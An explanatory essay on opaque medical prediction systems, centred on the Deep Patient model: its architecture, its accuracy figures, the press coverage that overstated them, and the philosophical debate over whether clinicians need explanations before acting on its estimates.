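# Can opaque medical AI be trusted? The Deep Patient case and the debate over explanation

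## What makes a medical prediction system opaque

A medical prediction system is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a whole hospital file, and returns an estimate. It might estimate that a shadow on the lung is probably a tumour, or that the patient has a one in five chance of developing diabetes within a year. Doctors have worked out simple versions on paper for decades. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rule for making estimates from thousands of past cases with known outcomes, instead of following a rule that a person wrote. The estimates can be very accurate, but the system's builders and the doctors who use it may not be able to say why a particular patient got a particular estimate. Researchers call such a system an opaque model, or a black box. Deep Patient, which a team at Mount Sinai in New York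 trained on about 700,000 patient records and published in 2016, became a standard example. People still disagree about whether doctors may act on such estimates, and on what conditions.

### From a points score to a deep network

Doctors have used the CHADS2 score to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. An 80-year-old with diabetes therefore scores 2. If she asks why, her doctor can point to her age and diabetes, and add that she would have scored 1 without the diabetes. The doctor can also see what the score leaves out, such as kidney disease, because the list has only five items.

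A deep neural network instead computes its estimate through layers of small units. As Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* described in 2016, the bottom layer takes in the data, each unit in the next layer combines the numbers it receives by a simple rule and passes the result up, and the top layer gives the answer. In a common version of the rule, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It passes on the total if it is above zero, and zero otherwise. During training, a computer compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the two agree.

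Anyone who has the file can print out every one of those weights. Why doesn't that settle the matter? A toy network shows the difficulty. Let B be 1 if a patient has high blood pressure and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if she takes a certain drug for it. The network has two middle units:

- unit 1 = max(0, B + D)
- unit 2 = max(0, B + D − 1)
- risk score = unit 1 − 2 × unit 2

A patient with high blood pressure scores 1 without the drug and 0 with it. Someone who takes the drug without having high blood pressure scores 1, perhaps because doctors also prescribe it for heart disease. So the drug lowers the score for some patients and raises it for others. But the drug has only two weights in this network, one into each middle unit, and both are +1, like the weights on blood pressure. You can't tell what the drug does to the score by reading these weights one by one, because its effect depends on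 all the weights together and on the patient.

If a model has two yes-or-no inputs, a person can work through all four possible combinations by hand. Twenty such inputs give more than a million combinations, and a hospital file holds far more than twenty items. Hod Lipson, a roboticist who helped write a program that searches for short formulas, told Scientific American that the program's models usually have a dozen parameters, while a neural network has millions.

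According to the same article, Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1991 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. He had trained a small network to steer a Humvee from camera images, and it drove well until the vehicle reached a bridge and swerved. Although Pomerleau had built the network himself, he found the fault only by testing the network's responses to many different images. It had been using the grass at the roadside to steer, and the bridge had none. Researchers now call this kind of feature a shortcut, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task.

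### Secrecy, complexity and missing medical knowledge

People who complain of a black box may mean any of three things, and the remedies have little in common.

One cause of opacity is secrecy. A company may decline to publish its model, training data or test results. Sometimes the company selling the medical product lacks this information itself, because many newer products are built on another firm's general-purpose model and, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), offer limited insight into that model's training data or design. Even a simple system can be secret, since a firm could sell a five-item score like CHADS2 without revealing the items. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Zittrain (2022) proposes one form of it, which is to put widely used but hidden data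 sets and algorithms in escrow, where academics could study them.

A medical prediction system can be fully disclosed and still be too complex to understand, and this is the sense of "opaque" that matters most in the medical debate. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines opaque models as those so complex that humans cannot comprehend why a given input produced a given output. Zittrain gives the example of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, whose builders know how they built it but not how it identifies a given picture correctly.

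A system can also be opaque because medical knowledge is missing. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, described a hypothetical case to Scientific American. A network trained on old mammograms, labelled by which women later developed breast cancer, learns to respond to a marker in healthy-looking tissue that no radiologist knows about. Even if someone then worked out exactly which pattern in the tissue raises the score, only biology could explain why that pattern comes before cancer. Such gaps, which Zittrain calls "intellectual debt", are familiar in medicine. He quotes the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, which states that its mechanism is unknown, and notes that chemists discovered aspirin in 1897 but how it works was not explained until 1995.

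An explanation of the model can overcome only the opacity that comes from complexity, by showing which of a patient's features raised or lowered the estimate. It does not disclose a company's files or explain the underlying biology, although it may help biologists decide where to look. How much it helps a doctor depends on what medicine already knows. Once Pomerleau had found out about the grass, he needed no further research to see that the network was relying on the wrong thing. A doctor who learned of Vedaldi's unknown tissue pattern could not tell from the explanation alone whether it was an early sign of cancer or an artefact of the machines that took the pictures.

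A developer can get such an account in two ways. The first is to build a readable model, one simple enough that a person can see how each input changes the output, such as CHADS2. The second is to keep the opaque model and apply another method to its output afterwards, which produces a post hoc explanation. The best-known kind is the heat map, which colours the regions of a scan by how much they mattered to the result. A post hoc explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model actually computed. A readable model doesn't have this problem because the model is itself the explanation.

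### Measuring and testing accuracy

Claims that a model is accurate rest on a few standard measures, which can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model gives ten patients scores between 0 and 1. The two who later fall ill scored 0.9 and 0.6. The eight who stay well scored 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. To use the model, a hospital must choose a cut-off and flag every patient who scores at or above it.

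| Measure | What it is | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of the ill whom the model flags | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Specificity | Share of the well whom it leaves alone | 6 of 8 (75%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Precision | Share of the flagged who are in fact ill | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| AUC | Chance that an ill patient outscores a well one | 15 of 16 pairs (0.94) | the same |

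AUC stands for "area under the curve", after the graph from which statisticians compute it. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.0. Researchers like AUC because it sums up a model in one number without requiring a cut-off. This is also a weakness, because decisions about patients use a specific cut-off, and AUC doesn't measure how well the model performs there.

Precision depends heavily on how common the illness is. In the example, one patient in five fell ill. If the same model, at the cut-off of 0.5, is used on 10,000 people of whom only 100 will fall ill, it flags all 100 and a quarter of the other 9,900, which is 2,475 people. Fewer than 4 in every 100 flagged people will fall ill, yet the AUC is still 0.94. A model for a rare disease may therefore have a high AUC and still produce many false alarms.

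Choosing the cut-off requires a judgement about harm. Anna Goldenberg of the SickKids Research Institute in Toronto, who was developing a model to predict cardiac arrest, told Undark for *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that for such conditions a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. She added that doctors may stop paying attention to a system that raises too many false alarms.

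All these figures mean little if they come from the training cases, because a large network can fit those almost perfectly, including their chance patterns. Validation means testing a model on other patients. In internal validation, these patients come from the same hospital. Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital and Regina Barzilay of MIT did this in 2019 for a model that predicts five-year breast cancer risk. They had mammograms from about 40,000 women and tested the model on about 4,000 of them. Undark reports that it did substantially better than the standard method. A model can still do well on such a test by using a shortcut, such as a quirk of the hospital's scanners, because the quirk is present in the test cases too. External validation, which uses patients from other hospitals, is more likely to expose such shortcuts.

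Prospective validation tests a system in live care. It can begin with the output hidden from clinicians. Goldenberg suggested this as the next step for her model, which would receive real-time data so that its predictions could be compared with what happened. Only a trial in which clinicians see and use the output can show whether patients do better, because even an accurate prediction doesn't help if no one can act on it. Such trials are scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by early December 2025. He could link 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and found 3 that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The search would have missed any study that its sponsor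 neither registered nor published, but doctors could not have learned from such a study either.

### Reliance and trust

Much of the debate is framed in terms of trust, a word Holm finds confusing here. He borrows a distinction from philosophy between reliability and genuine trust. People rely on an alarm clock because it usually works. If it fails, they may be annoyed, but they can't hold it responsible as they would a friend who had promised to wake them. Trust in this stricter sense requires the trusted party to have the right motives and to answer for what it does. A neural network has no motives, so on Holm's account it can be reliable but not trustworthy. The same holds for CHADS2, since a readable model still can't answer for itself. Trust in the strict sense can only be placed in people: the doctor, the manufacturer or the regulator.

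Holm concludes that the supposed problem of trust is really about when a clinician is justified in using the output of an accurate but opaque model to decide what to do. Some hold that the clinician must have an explanation of the output, while others think proper validation is enough.

### What is in use in late 2026

The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September, up from 1,451 a year before, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, cardiovascular medicine for 154 and neurology for 76. The FDA authorised all but 61 through its 510(k) route, which requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The list does not show how often anyone uses a device,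 and it omits software outside the FDA's remit, including some programs that advise doctors. Prediction from patient records, as in Deep Patient, is common in hospitals. The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health record system in 2024.

Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have entered care largely outside this process. They are a type of generative AI. In a 2024 survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% already had generative AI built into their record systems, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review. By Mesko's count, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI as of September 2026. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices and asked for comments by 19 October.

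## Deep Patient: what it did and what was never explained

Deep Patient has two parts. A neural network condenses a patient's hospital file into 500 numbers, and a separate set of classifiers uses those numbers to estimate the patient's risk of each of 78 diseases. Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) were mainly interested in the 500 numbers, which they wanted to serve as a general-purpose summary of a patient that could also help with choosing treatments or finding people for clinical trials. They used disease prediction to test the summary's quality.

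### From a hospital file to 500 numbers

In March 2015, Mount Sinai's data warehouse held records on about 4.2 million patients. The team kept the roughly 1.2 million with at least one coded diagnosis between 1980 and 2014. The system received records up to the end of 2013 and had to predict new diagnoses made in 2014. The team used about 705,000 patients' records to train the network, 200,000 to train the classifiers, 5,000 for tuning and 76,214 for the final test, with no patient in more than one group.

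A neural network needs numbers, so the team turned each patient's file into a long list of them. For diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, they counted how often each code appeared. For doctors' free-text notes, a program picked out the medical terms, dropped those the doctor had negated (as in "no chest pain") and marked those that concerned the patient's family. This produced about two million terms, which the team reduced to 300 topics, each a group of terms that tend to occur together. The list recorded how much of a patient's notes fell under each topic. It also included age, sex and race. After discarding items that appeared in more than 80% of patients or in fewer than five patients, the team had 41,072 items per patient. The average patient had nonzero values for fewer than 300 of them.

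Deep Patient condensed this list with a stack of three denoising autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. Deep Patient's middle layer had 500 units, far too few to copy 41,072 values individually, so the network had to use regularities in the data, such as the fact that people who take metformin usually have diabetes.

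"Denoising" means that the training program set a random fraction of the items in each patient's list to zero, and the network had to reconstruct the original list. Suppose a file contains a diabetes code, a metformin prescription and several blood sugar tests, and the program blanks out the metformin. The network can restore it only if its weights reflect that these items tend to occur together. Miotto and colleagues compare the blanks to the drugs and diagnoses missing from real hospital files.

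In symbols, let x be a patient's list, with every item scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training repeats three steps:

- Damage: x̃ = x with a random fraction of its items set to 0
- Encode: y = s(Wx̃ + b)
- Decode: z = s(Wᵀy + b′)

W is a table of weights with 500 rows and 41,072 columns, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b and b′ are lists of constants. The function s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. So y is a list of 500 numbers, and z is an attempted reconstruction of the original 41,072.

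The program adjusts W, b and b′ to bring z as close as possible to the original x. It measures the gap by cross-entropy, which is −[x log z + (1 − x) log(1 − z)] for each item, added up over the whole list. If an item's true value is 1, the penalty is about 0.1 when the network rebuilds it as 0.9 and about 2.3 when it rebuilds it as 0.1.

After training the autoencoder, the team discarded its decoder and put each patient's undamaged list through the encoder. The resulting 500 numbers became the input to a second autoencoder of the same kind, whose output went into a third and final one. The 500 numbers it produced are the "deep patient". None of these steps gave the network any information about who later fell ill.

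### From 500 numbers to 78 diseases

The predictions came from random forests, an older method than deep learning. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 212 is above 0.4, and ends in an estimate. A random forest grows many such trees on different random samples of the data and combines their answers. The team grew 100 trees for each of 78 diseases. To choose the diseases, they started with 231 groups of diagnoses and kept those with at least ten patients in the training data. A practising physician then removed conditions that were too vague or that could not be expected to be predictable from a hospital file, such as injuries and HIV.

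This arrangement makes predictions hard to explain. A researcher can measure which inputs mattered most to a random forest, and the top one might be feature 212. But feature 212 has no medical name. It is a mixture of 500 features from the layer below. Each of those is a mixture of 500 features from the next layer down, and each of those is a mixture of 41,072 codes, topics and personal details. The three encoders contain about 21 million weights between them, and the forests contain 7,800 trees.

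Miotto and colleagues acknowledged that the features were "not easily interpretable" and proposed pairing the system with feature selection tools to help clinicians understand what drove a given prediction. They left it to future work to find out what rules the algorithm had discovered, how to display them and whether any were new.

### How well it predicted

The team compared Deep Patient with simpler ways of summarising the same files. One used the 41,072 raw items unchanged. Another used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique for combining items that vary together into a small number of weighted sums. Three other methods did no better than PCA on average. The team fed every summary into random forests of the same design, so that only the summary differed. The table gives the AUC for predicting a new diagnosis within a year.

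| Disease | Deep Patient | PCA | Raw items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 78 | 0.773 | 0.696 | 0.659 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.853 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.794 |
| Heart attack | 0.847 | 0.775 | 0.771 |
| Liver cancer | 0.886 | 0.867 | 0.830 |
| Multiple myeloma | 0.849 | 0.739 | 0.783 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.859 | 0.820 | 0.692 |

Deep Patient had the highest AUC for every disease except cancers of the brain and nervous system, where PCA scored 0.757 and Deep Patient 0.742. The gains are real, but Miotto and colleagues overstate some of them. They report improvements of more than 60% in AUC for several diseases, including prostate cancer, but by their own figures its AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.859, which is 24%. Every method did poorly on some of the most common conditions. High blood pressure, diabetes without complications and disorders of blood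 fats all scored below 0.600, not far above guessing.

The schizophrenia result matters most for the later debate, because people cited it as the great puzzle of Deep Patient. A random forest trained on the raw items, without deep learning, already scored 0.791, and the neural network added 0.062. So a much older method could find most of what predicts schizophrenia in these records, using inputs that still had names. The team could have checked which codes that forest relied on, but they do not report doing so.

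A second test measured how well the system could pick out the right disease for a particular patient. Among the 16,374 people who received a new diagnosis within 30 days, the disease that Deep Patient ranked highest was correct for 39%, compared with 32% when the raw items were used. Deep Patient's figure over 180 days was 42%. When it suggested three diseases per patient, 28% of its suggestions over 30 days were correct. A perfect system would have scored 49%, because most patients got fewer than three new diagnoses in that time. Miotto and colleagues describe this performance as about 55% correct, which makes sense only as a share of that 49% maximum.

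### Why an accuracy of 0.929 says little

Miotto and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.929 for Deep Patient, meaning that about 93% of all its predictions, positive and negative, were correct. This doesn't show that the system was useful, because when a disease is rare, nearly all of the correct predictions are that somebody won't get it, and those are easy to make.

Take some invented numbers. Out of 10,000 patients, 1% will fall ill. A model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

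| | Will fall ill | Will stay well |
|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alarm | 80 | 990 |
| Model raises no alarm | 20 | 8,910 |

The model is correct for 80 + 8,910 = 8,990 of the 10,000 patients, so its accuracy is 89.9%. Yet only 80 of its 1,070 alarms are correct, or about 7.5%. A program that predicted that nobody would fall ill would miss every case and be 99% accurate.

The F-score is more informative here because it leaves out the patients the model correctly cleared. It is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. The invented model has an F-score of only 0.14 despite its nearly 90% accuracy. Deep Patient scored 0.181, at a cut-off the team chose to balance precision against sensitivity. This was more than double the 0.084 for the raw items and better than any rival method, but still low. If a model with an F-score of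 0.181 catches half of the people who will develop a disease, only about one in nine of its alarms is correct.

### What the test left out

The test included only patients with at least ten earlier records and at least one new diagnosis in 2014, 76,214 people in all. If a hospital ran the system on all its patients, many of them would get no new diagnosis that year, and the share of false alarms would probably be higher.

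Requiring ten records also skews a sample towards sick people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, and compared them by the grade of overall health that anaesthetists assign before an operation. Severely ill patients, in class 4, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, in class 1, and drug orders on nearly seven times as many.

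All the patients came from a single hospital system, so the validation was internal. Miotto and colleagues said they aimed to repeat the work on other institutions' records. The design also left out the order of events, because it combined up to 34 years of records into a single list.

The team showed that Deep Patient's way of preparing hospital data worked better than five others. They used random forests to score every summary and did not try a readable model, so we don't know how well one would have done on the same files. They also did not compare Deep Patient with doctors or with the risk scores that doctors already use.

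An average over 76,214 patients can't show how stable Deep Patient's score was for any one of them. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues studied a different type of neural network for hospital records in *Analyzing the role of model uncertainty for electronic health records*. They note that changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting point, can change the risk that an otherwise well-tuned network gives a particular patient. Measures such as AUC do not capture this variation. Nobody has reported whether Deep Patient's scores were stable when the seed changed.

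Miotto and colleagues stressed the limitation that Deep Patient had a count of how often doctors had ordered each laboratory test, but not the results. A patient with three normal blood sugar readings and a patient with three alarming ones looked the same in this data. The team explained that results are hard to process on this scale because hospitals record them in different units and formats.

### How Deep Patient became famous

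Deep Patient reached a wide public through the journalist Will Knight's article *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, published in MIT Technology Review in April 2017. Knight (2017) wrote that the program had proved "incredibly good at predicting disease". Joel Dudley, who led the Mount Sinai team, told him that many methods were "pretty good" at this, but "[t]his was just way better", according to an extract on the hospital's page about the article.

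Knight argued that nobody really understands how the most advanced algorithms work, and that deep learning should not take over tasks such as diagnosis unless its creators find ways to make it more understandable. He used Deep Patient as an example. In a passage that the design blog Big Medium reproduced, Knight reported that the system seemed to anticipate schizophrenia surprisingly well, though doctors find it notoriously hard to predict, and that Dudley still didn't know how the program did it. "We can build these models," Dudley told him, "but we don't know how they work."

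Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The team knew, and had published, how they built the network, what input it received and what each step computed. They did not know which features of a patient's file led to a high score for schizophrenia, or whether they could learn anything about the disease from those features.

In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, also from 2017, Dudley was less concerned about opacity than many readers concluded from his words, so long as clinical trials could show such models to be safe. "[A] huge number of drugs we give are black boxes," he said. He wanted to know how Deep Patient made its predictions mainly because that might help doctors understand and treat disease.

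Both articles were written for the general public, and they differ from the 2016 paper in several places.

| In the press | In the paper |
|---|---|
| "90 different diseases" (Dudley, in Scientific American) | 78 diseases |
| "very high accuracy" (Dudley, in the same article) | Mean AUC of 0.773, and below 0.600 for some common conditions |
| Data included test results (Knight and Scientific American) | Counts of tests, without the results |
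| 12 years of records (Scientific American) | Records from 1980 to 2013, with up to 12 years of follow-up for a patient |
| Forecasts came "months before a doctor would make the call" (Scientific American) | Forecasts of diagnoses that doctors recorded in the following year, with no data on when they first suspected them |

The difference in the number of diseases hardly matters, but together the other differences give an impression the study does not support, that a machine examined patients' blood chemistry and detected illness before any doctor suspected it. Enthusiasm was also more restrained outside specialist journalism. Ching, Himmelstein and colleagues (2018) reviewed the whole field in *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* and judged that deep learning's improvements over earlier methods had been "modest in general".

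### Was it picking up what doctors already suspected?

Dudley told Scientific American that Deep Patient could make its predictions "without ever having talked to an expert". But a hospital file largely records what experts did, including the tests they ordered, the drugs they prescribed and the notes they wrote. The system may therefore have predicted schizophrenia by picking up signs that doctors already suspected it but had not yet entered the diagnosis.

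Suppose a young man starts hearing voices in the summer of 2013. His doctor refers him to a psychiatrist, who prescribes an antipsychotic and orders blood tests to rule out other causes. The standard American criteria for schizophrenia require signs of illness to have lasted at least six months, so the psychiatrist does not enter the diagnosis code until February 2014. Deep Patient would use his 2013 records to predict the February code. A high score would count as a correct prediction in the test, but his psychiatrist would already have suspected schizophrenia.

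Nobody has published a test of this hypothesis on Deep Patient, but there is good evidence that doctors' behaviour leaves a strong signal in hospital records. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), whether the test had been ordered was associated with survival, whatever the result. They also compared the result with the timing of the order, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests for which either helped.

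The white blood cell count shows how this can happen. Agniel and colleagues found that 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at that time. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test ordered then suggests that somebody was worried. Orders for some other tests were associated with higher survival. Cholesterol tests were one example, presumably because they are part of a routine check-up.

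These results apply only partly to Deep Patient. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, each built on a single kind of test, and predicted survival rather than new diagnoses. They also point out that some blood values vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test may carry some biological information too. Their most striking result, on timing, is not directly relevant because Deep Patient's lists contained no times. Their finding about the existence of an order is more relevant, because Deep Patient's only laboratory data were counts of orders.

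Deep Patient's results fit the hypothesis fairly well. It did badly on high blood pressure and on diabetes without complications. Miotto and colleagues explain that doctors screen for these conditions in routine check-ups, so the number of tests doesn't distinguish the people who have them. A system that depended on doctors' suspicions would be expected to do badly here, because a test that everybody gets doesn't show that a doctor suspected anything. Diabetes with complications, by contrast, had the highest AUC of the ten diseases listed in the paper. Many of those patients' files would already have recorded diabetes, along with the drugs and frequent tests that go with it, and the system may have needed little more information than that.

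None of this proves the hypothesis. A file also contains earlier illnesses and treatments that may raise a person's risk of a disease no doctor has suspected yet, and the network may have combined these in ways that helped it predict the disease. Both explanations could be true, to different degrees for different diseases.

Researchers could measure how much of Deep Patient's performance came from doctors already suspecting a disease. They could delete the last six or twelve months of records before each diagnosis and see how much of the AUC survived. Deep Patient's test had no such gap, so tests from late December could help predict a diagnosis in early January. They could also train one model on the test orders alone and another on the results alone. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a similar check on a later model for cancer patients.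 The paper acknowledges that doctors often order tests because they suspect something, and it reports control analyses that measured how much the pattern of testing contributed to the model's predictions.

Whether Deep Patient's scores reflect doctors' existing suspicions matters for how a hospital could use the system. A score that reflects a psychiatrist's suspicion is of little use to that psychiatrist, who already has it, although it might help a surgeon who has never met the patient. The score may also fail to transfer to other hospitals, where doctors order tests according to different habits, and it may drift as habits change. Relying on doctors' suspicions is not quite the same as the shortcuts that researchers have found in imaging models, such as a dependence on the type of scanner, because a doctor's suspicion usually has something to do with the disease.

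### Later attempts at explanation

Dudley tried to work out indirectly how Deep Patient made its predictions. According to Scientific American, he looked for clusters of patients with the same diagnosis and calculated what they had in common. He found links between diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, and a sign that metformin might protect certain patients against Alzheimer's. Such analysis can suggest ideas for medical research, but it doesn't show how the model computed its predictions, because patients may share features that the model never used.

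The team extended the approach with a new network called ConvAE. *Deep representation learning of electronic health records* (Landi, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include Miotto and Dudley, describes how they trained it on the records of 1.6 million Mount Sinai patients. Unlike Deep Patient, ConvAE takes some account of the order of events. The team used it to group patients with any of eight complex diseases, and compared the results with those of Deep Patient and other methods. ConvAE's groups were purer, scoring 0.31 against Deep Patient's 0.24, where 1 would mean that every group contained only one disease.

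To interpret the groups, Landi and colleagues listed the most common diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures in each, and a clinical expert reviewed the lists. Type 2 diabetes split into three groups that a doctor can recognise: patients with mild symptoms who took metformin, patients with damage to small blood vessels and complications in the kidneys and nerves, and patients with serious heart disease. The grouping also gives a reason for caution about linking metformin and Alzheimer's, since patients on metformin may do better because their diabetes is milder.

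The descriptions contain many traces of doctors' investigations. Landi and colleagues take the frequent kidney tests in one diabetes group as a sign that doctors were monitoring for kidney disease. In one group of Parkinson's patients, 13% had brain scans, which usually can't diagnose Parkinson's, and the team suggests that doctors were trying to rule out something else. They read the records of younger Alzheimer's patients in the same way. These examples show that doctors' suspicions were visible in Mount Sinai's files and that researchers noticed them when they looked at the groups. They don't settle what Deep Patient was doing, because ConvAE is a different network with a different task.

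Deep Patient, the best-known example of opaque medical AI, appears to have been a research system that its makers tested on old records, rather than one that guided anyone's care. In 2016, Miotto and colleagues described installing it in a hospital's record system as a future step. Scientific American called it "experimental" in 2017, and by 2020 it was a benchmark for a newer research model.

### Would opening the box have explained the disease?

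The philosopher Emily Sullivan opens *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) with Deep Patient as an example of a model that seems to trade understanding for accuracy. She argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from such a model is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

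Sullivan's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In 1971, Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board was segregated, even though the rule never required more than 30% of a coin's neighbours to match it. The model is easy to follow and nothing in it is hidden, but Sullivan holds that it could not explain why any real city was segregated until researchers gathered evidence, years later, that people's preferences about their neighbours' race affect where they live. Before that, it showed only how segregation could arise. Someone can also learn from the model by running it on a computer without knowing how the program carries out each step.

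Deep Patient is in much the same position as Vedaldi's hypothetical mammogram network. A full account of its 21 million weights might show that a high score for schizophrenia depends on a certain mixture of drugs, tests and topics in doctors' notes. Only evidence from outside the model could settle whether that mixture reflects an early stage of the illness, a side effect of treatment or a psychiatrist's suspicion.

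I think Sullivan's argument is right about this much, but opacity does more harm in Deep Patient's case than in Schelling's. Researchers could test Schelling's idea because they knew what it was.

With Deep Patient, nobody could say which pattern needed testing. Some access to the model's workings would have helped, if only in deciding what evidence to collect.

Sullivan also limits her claim to explanations of a phenomenon, such as segregation or a disease. She notes that people who discuss machine learning often use "explanation" to mean instead an account of how a model operates that would justify a decision. A psychiatrist who changes a patient's drugs because of a model's score may need that second kind of explanation even if schizophrenia itself remains unexplained.

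## The view that clinicians and patients are owed reasons

Some people hold that a doctor should not act on a system's output unless somebody can give reasons for it. They don't think accurate predictions in the past are enough, because the doctor has to decide what to do for one patient, who has to live with the decision. Researchers were already making this demand in the early 1980s, before deep learning, of medical programs that people had written by hand and could read line by line.

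### Swartout and the digitalis program

Digitalis is a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. In the 1970s, a team at MIT wrote the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) describes asking medical students and fellows to run the program in 1979 and voice any questions. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer the question himself, explaining that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

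The program had no way to produce that answer. It could print its steps in English, and Swartout (1981) reproduces some of them in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. For example, if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program set a reduction factor to 0.75, but it did not record why calcium mattered. High calcium, like digitalis itself, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from the natural pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm. The programmers had to know this to write the rule, but the program could apply the rule without that information. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

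He therefore distinguished between describing what a program does and justifying it by showing that its actions are reasonable given the principles of the field. His own system, XPLAIN, could do some of both. It wrote the dosing program from stored medical facts and general methods, and recorded how it used them. When a doctor asked about a step, XPLAIN could look up the medical fact behind it.

Swartout based his case for justification on how doctors consult each other. A doctor who asks a specialist for advice may want to know whether the specialist considered some factor, or how much a particular finding mattered, and expects a defence based on sound medical principles. Swartout concluded that most physicians would not accept a program that "only collects data and provides a final answer". He also saw a practical use for justification, because rules that work for most patients can fail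 for unusual ones, and a doctor who sees the program's reasoning may notice that a patient is unusual.

The claim about what physicians would accept was a prediction. Swartout did not formally analyze the 1979 sessions, which were not designed to test the claim. His solution also doesn't work for Deep Patient. XPLAIN could record reasons because people had them before the program existed, but nobody had a medical reason for any of Deep Patient's 21 million weights.

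### The argument from clinical judgement

A doctor usually knows things about a patient that bear on a model's estimate, and sometimes they point the other way. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, follow the philosopher Krishnan in calling this the "reconciliation problem". Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A model's estimate and a doctor's own assessment will sometimes disagree.
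2. To settle the disagreement rationally, the doctor needs to know what the estimate rests on.
3. An opaque model does not show this.
4. So the doctor cannot settle the disagreement rationally, and can only defer to the model or ignore it.

In a hypothetical case, a model puts a patient's risk of a disease at 10%, and her doctor knows of a family history that triples the odds. If the estimate doesn't yet reflect the family history, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the risk is 25%. If it does, the risk is still 10%, and raising it would count the same fact twice. A list of the model's inputs would help only partly. Even if the family history isn't in her file, earlier doctors may have ordered extra tests because of it, and the model may have used those.

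Step 2 is the questionable one. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that information about a system's reliability can sometimes justify a doctor in accepting or overriding its output. If a model was right in nine out of ten past disagreements with doctors, it is rational to defer to it without knowing the reasons for its output. But someone must have recorded how those disagreements turned out, in patients reasonably similar to the current one.

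Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, shift the argument from what a doctor can know to what happens to patients. Alex John London had called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because less accurate models put patients at risk. They reply that a prediction's benefit to a patient depends on what people do with it, and that doctors might not use an accurate system they can't understand. A less accurate system that they do understand could therefore do more good. Suppose an opaque model flags 90 of 100 sick patients and doctors act on 60% of its flags, so 54 patients get treatment. If an interpretable model flags only 80 but doctors act on 80% of those flags, 64 get treatment.

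The numbers are again invented, but research supports the idea. Hatherley and colleagues cite studies of "algorithm aversion", in which people keep rejecting a system's advice even though following it would produce better results. This is most common when people are experts in the field, have seen the system make a mistake, or find the system opaque. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if doctors' preference for readable systems is only a prejudice, designers have a reason to build them, because a system has no benefit if doctors refuse to use it.

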